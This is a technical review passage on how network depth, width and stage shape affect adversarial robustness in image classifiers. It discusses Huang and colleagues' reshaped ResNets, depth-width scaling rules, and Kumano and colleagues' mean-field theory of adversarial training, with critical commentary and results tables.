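Huang and colleagues explain their results as a trade-off. Adversarial training needs a large network, but extra width and depth increase their upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. They argue that shrinking the last stage gives the best balance.

A convolution's factor in the bound depends on the side length of the picture, so under He initialisation it falls from about 29 in the first stage to about 6.6 in the last. If all layers have the same weight variance, the factor is still more than twice as large in the first stage as in the last. Removing first-stage blocks would therefore reduce the bound most, but in the experiments it made the networks less robust.

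Huang and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly in the trained networks. They used PGD to find a perturbed version $x'_i$ of each test image and calculated

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x'_i)\|_1}{\|x_i-x'_i\|_\infty},$$

first with f as the final scores and then with f as the output of each residual block. The table compares these measurements with the stable fraction.

| Change to the network | Sensitivity of the altered stages | Sensitivity of the final scores | Stable fraction |
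|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower first stage | lower | not lower | lower |
| Narrower second stage | lower | lower | lower |
| Narrower last stage | lower | lower | higher |
| Factors 20, 20, 8 instead of 12, 12, 12 | higher in the first two, lower in the last | lower | higher |

The last two rows fit the explanation, but the first two don't. A less sensitive first stage didn't make the whole network less sensitive. Narrowing the second stage made the network less sensitive, but attacks then changed more of its predictions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the last stage has the most influence because it is closest to the output, and acknowledge that their theorem only accounts for interactions between adjacent layers.

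The block measurements also depend on the number of channels, because they add up the changes in all of a block's outputs. A wider block therefore gets a higher value even if each output changes by the same amount. There are always ten final scores, but their scale can vary between networks, and Huang and colleagues don't correct for it. The stable fraction has neither problem. Higher clean accuracy tends to lower it, because standard PGD leaves nearly all wrong predictions unchanged. The reshaped network was higher on both, so its predictions probably did become more stable, whatever the reason.

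Reduced overfitting may also explain the gain. The last stage of the standard network holds about three quarters of the parameters, so shrinking it could make the training images harder to memorise. The AutoAttack gain was smallest with 500,000 extra images, as expected if reshaping reduces overfitting. The change in accuracy late in training gives mixed evidence. Between the best and the final checkpoint, AutoAttack accuracy under TRADES fell by 3.4 points in the standard network and 2.6 in the reshaped one, but under the min-max objective it fell by 3.1 and 3.3 points respectively.

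### Rules for combining depth and width

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied depth and width together in more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks. The researchers used three datasets and four attacks, and repeated each experiment with different random seeds. They also compared networks with equal amounts of computation, which avoids the main problem with matching parameter counts.

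One study found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than wide, shallow ones, and that the best ratio of depth to width was 7:3. The study measured depth in residual blocks and width by the widening factor. WideResNet-70-16, for example, has 11 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 16. Computation grows in proportion to the number of blocks and to the square of the widening factor, so with the same amount of computation, a uniform network with a ratio of 7:3 would have about 25 blocks per stage and a widening factor between 10 and 11, for a total of more than 150 layers.

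Huang, Lu and colleagues report that WideResNets scaled by their full rule are about 2 points more robust than standard ones, with about half the parameters. Trading width for depth equally in all stages can't halve the parameters at constant computation, because parameter count and computation depend on depth and width in the same way. The reduction must come from dividing depth and width unequally between the stages, most likely by giving less to the last one.

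The two groups therefore probably agree about the last stage, but they enlarge networks differently. Huang and colleagues' largest network still has five blocks per stage, with a widening factor of 20 in the first two stages. Under the later rule, most of that computation would go to depth. With 500,000 extra images, the best accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.5% for the earlier design, with weight averaging, and 63.7% for the later one. This doesn't settle which shape is better, because Huang, Lu and colleagues also changed the blocks and the training schedule.

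The design of the blocks mattered at least as much as their number. In a network with 11 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 16, replacing the standard block with a new design raised accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 56.8% to 60.5%, with almost the same size and computation. The standard block has two 3×3 convolutions. The new one places a 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions and splits it into groups of channels, with some groups taking the output of others as input. A signal can therefore pass through more layers in each new block, so some of this gain may come from extra depth that isn't reflected in the number of blocks.

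Other studies give less guidance on the ratio of depth to width. According to Huang, Lu and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues found that deeper models did better, while Mok and colleagues found no clear relationship between depth or width and robustness. *Robust Principles* (2023) applies three design principles for convolutional networks together. They raised the AutoAttack accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 from 65.0% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8% to 38.7% on CIFAR-100, and that of a ResNet-101 on ImageNet from 39.8% to 46.3%. Because these gains come from all three principles combined, they don't show which ratio is best. The ImageNet gain is about ten times what Huang and colleagues got from reshaping a ResNet-50. The training and attacks differed, but the size of the difference suggests that much of the larger gain came from something other than narrowing the last stage.

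More recent record-setting networks follow these rules only in part. The WideResNet-82-8 of Bartoldson and colleagues has 13 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 8, so it is much closer to 7:3 than the WideResNet-70-16 it outperformed, though it also had better training data. Their most robust network, WideResNet-94-16, has 15 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 16 throughout, so it is far from the recommended ratio and does not narrow in the last stage. If a large last stage reduces robustness through overfitting, training on 500 million samples would explain why this network could use one successfully.

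A standard vision transformer has no stages, because every block has the same width and handles the same number of image patches. The advice about the last stage therefore has no direct equivalent. ViT-L has 24 blocks of width 1,024, and ViT-B has 12 of width 768. Wu, Song and colleagues gained 0.9 points in 2025 by switching from ViT-B to ViT-L, which doubled the depth but also increased the width by a third.

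### A mean-field theory of adversarial training

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, extend the theory of wide random networks to the start of adversarial training. Their networks are fully connected, with L trainable layers of width m between a fixed random input layer and a fixed random output layer. The training objective adds two terms: the ordinary loss, and the largest change in the scores that an attacker can cause,

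$$\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|.$$

The theory starts from the gradient of a random ReLU network at a fixed input. If the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/m$, each layer multiplies the average squared gradient by $\chi_1=\sigma_w^2/2$. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the largest change in a score is then about

$$\varepsilon\kappa\,\chi_1^{L/2}, \qquad \kappa=\sqrt{2d/\pi},$$

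where κ is 22 for MNIST. Kumano and colleagues treat this as an upper bound over all inputs, although the calculation covers only one. By Dirksen and colleagues' result for very wide networks, the difference is only a factor of about √ln(eL).

They then put this formula in place of the attack. Since $\chi_1$ is proportional to the average squared weight, minimising the formula means shrinking the weights. Starting from $\chi_1=1$, which is He initialisation, they derive

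$$\sigma_w^2(t) = \sigma_w^2(0)\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon\kappa\,t}{2m}\right),$$

where t is the number of training steps times the learning rate. A wider network spreads the same pressure over more weights, so each weight shrinks more slowly.

This shrinkage is dangerous for a plain network, which has no residual connections. A training gradient that passes back through L layers is multiplied by $\chi_1^L$, so a deep plain network needs $\chi_1$ close to 1 to train at all. This is why its initialisation matters. But adversarial training immediately pushes $\chi_1$ below 1, so even He initialisation only delays the training failure. With 20 layers, a 37% fall in the weight variance makes the gradient 10,000 times smaller.

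In a residual network the factor is $1+\sigma_w^2/2$, because the input of each block also passes straight through. This can't fall below 1 however small the weights become, so the gradient can't vanish. It could still explode if the weights started too large, but adversarial training reduces that risk by shrinking them. Kumano and colleagues also state that residual networks remain trainable without careful initialisation. They didn't test this claim, because it is difficult to start a network in an untrainable state without causing numerical errors.

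They did test the rest on MNIST. In ten-layer networks, the weight variance fell faster under adversarial training than under ordinary training, with or without a penalty on large weights. It fell more slowly at a width of 2,000 than at 1,000, as the formula predicts. In another experiment, ordinary training worked for networks of many depths and widths, but adversarial training failed for deep, narrow networks unless they were residual. A plain 20-layer network, for example, failed to train at a width of 256 but trained at 512.

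Kumano and colleagues fitted the location of this boundary to their results rather than predicting it. The formula includes the length of time over which the theory holds, which they set to 160 because that value matched the results. They also give the attack radius as 0.3 in the main text and 0.1 in the appendix. With 20 layers, the formula puts the boundary at a width of about 480 for a radius of 0.1 and about 1,450 for 0.3, so only the smaller radius fits the reported failure at width 256 and success at 512.

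A larger limitation is that the theory assumes the weights keep nearly their initial distribution, and Kumano and colleagues say it is valid only for early training. They tested the variance formula over a fall in variance of less than 0.1%, while the failure of a 20-layer network requires a fall of 37%. The experiments show that deep, narrow plain networks do fail, but not that the weights keep shrinking at the predicted rate until then.

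The theory also leaves out batch normalisation, which most of the image networks in these experiments use. Batch normalisation largely cancels the scale of the weights before it, so the failure described here would not occur in the same way. The residual connections in a WideResNet may therefore matter less for adversarial training than the theory implies.

Kumano and colleagues also conclude that smaller starting weights can't reduce sensitivity without making a network untrainable. In one of their examples, they reduce the variance of the input weights from 1/d to 1/d², and the signal almost disappears. Melamed and colleagues' networks, however, trained successfully with much smaller first-layer weights than usual. The results probably differ because the input layer in Kumano and colleagues' theory stays fixed, while the weights of an ordinary first layer can grow during training.

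### The capacity measure

Kumano and colleagues also argue that adversarial training reduces a network's capacity, and that depth speeds up the loss. They measure capacity with the Fisher–Rao norm, which at a single input is

$$\sum_k \left(w\cdot\nabla_w f_k(x)\right)^2,$$

where w lists all the trainable weights and the sum runs over the scores. For a plain network without biases that starts at $\chi_1=1$, they find that its average per score is

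$$L-\frac{\varepsilon\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{tL^2}{m},$$

or L − tL²/m apart from the constant. A deeper network starts with more capacity but loses it faster, and a wider network keeps it for longer. For MNIST with a radius of 0.1 and a width of 1,000, the value at t = 10 is 8.9 with ten layers, 15.5 with 20 and 8.5 with 80. They recommend increasing the width in proportion to the square of the depth.

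The measure says little about which functions the network can learn. Without biases, doubling all the weights in one layer doubles every score, so $w\cdot\nabla_w f_k$ is exactly L times the score $f_k$. The Fisher–Rao norm is therefore L² times the sum of the squared scores, and its decline during training simply means that the scores are shrinking. Halving every score would reduce this "capacity" by three quarters without changing any prediction. (The formula above starts at L instead of L² because the derivation drops the products of different weights. Kumano and colleagues acknowledge that these don't always cancel, and leave them out of their measurements too.)

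Over 500 training steps on MNIST, the norm started higher and fell faster in deeper networks, and extra width slowed the fall. To see whether this matters after full training, Kumano and colleagues trained residual networks for 200 epochs and tested them with AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The table gives the networks' robust accuracy on MNIST.

| Width | 5 layers | 10 layers | 15 layers | 20 layers |
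|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8% | 13.1% | 9.8% | 8.7% |
| 250 | 45.8% | 49.8% | 47.0% | 48.1% |
| 500 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| 1,000 | 89.8% | 88.4% | 87.3% | 87.9% |

Width mattered far more than depth. A network with five layers of 500 units has as many trainable weights as one with 20 layers of 250, but the wider network reached 79.2% and the deeper one 48.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the same two networks reached 51.7% and 34.0%.

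These results support the advice to use wide layers, but not the formula behind it. A network with 10 layers of 250 units has the same L²/m as one with 20 layers of 1,000, yet their robust accuracies are 49.8% and 87.9%. At a width of 1,000, going from five layers to 20 makes L²/m 16 times larger but lowers robust accuracy by only 1.9 points.

The narrowest networks did no better than guessing, so they may have failed to learn under this objective rather than learned fragile classifiers. The table doesn't include clean accuracy, which would show whether they had learned anything.

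The advantage of width here need not conflict with the finding that deep, narrow residual networks do best on CIFAR-10, because "narrow" means something different in the two cases. A fully connected layer of 125 units reduces the 784 pixels of an MNIST image to 125 numbers. The first stage of a WideResNet-34-10 has only 160 channels, but it computes each of them at 1,024 positions, so each layer in that stage outputs 163,840 numbers. A convolutional network can therefore trade many channels for depth and still have layers that are much less restrictive than the narrow ones in the MNIST experiment.
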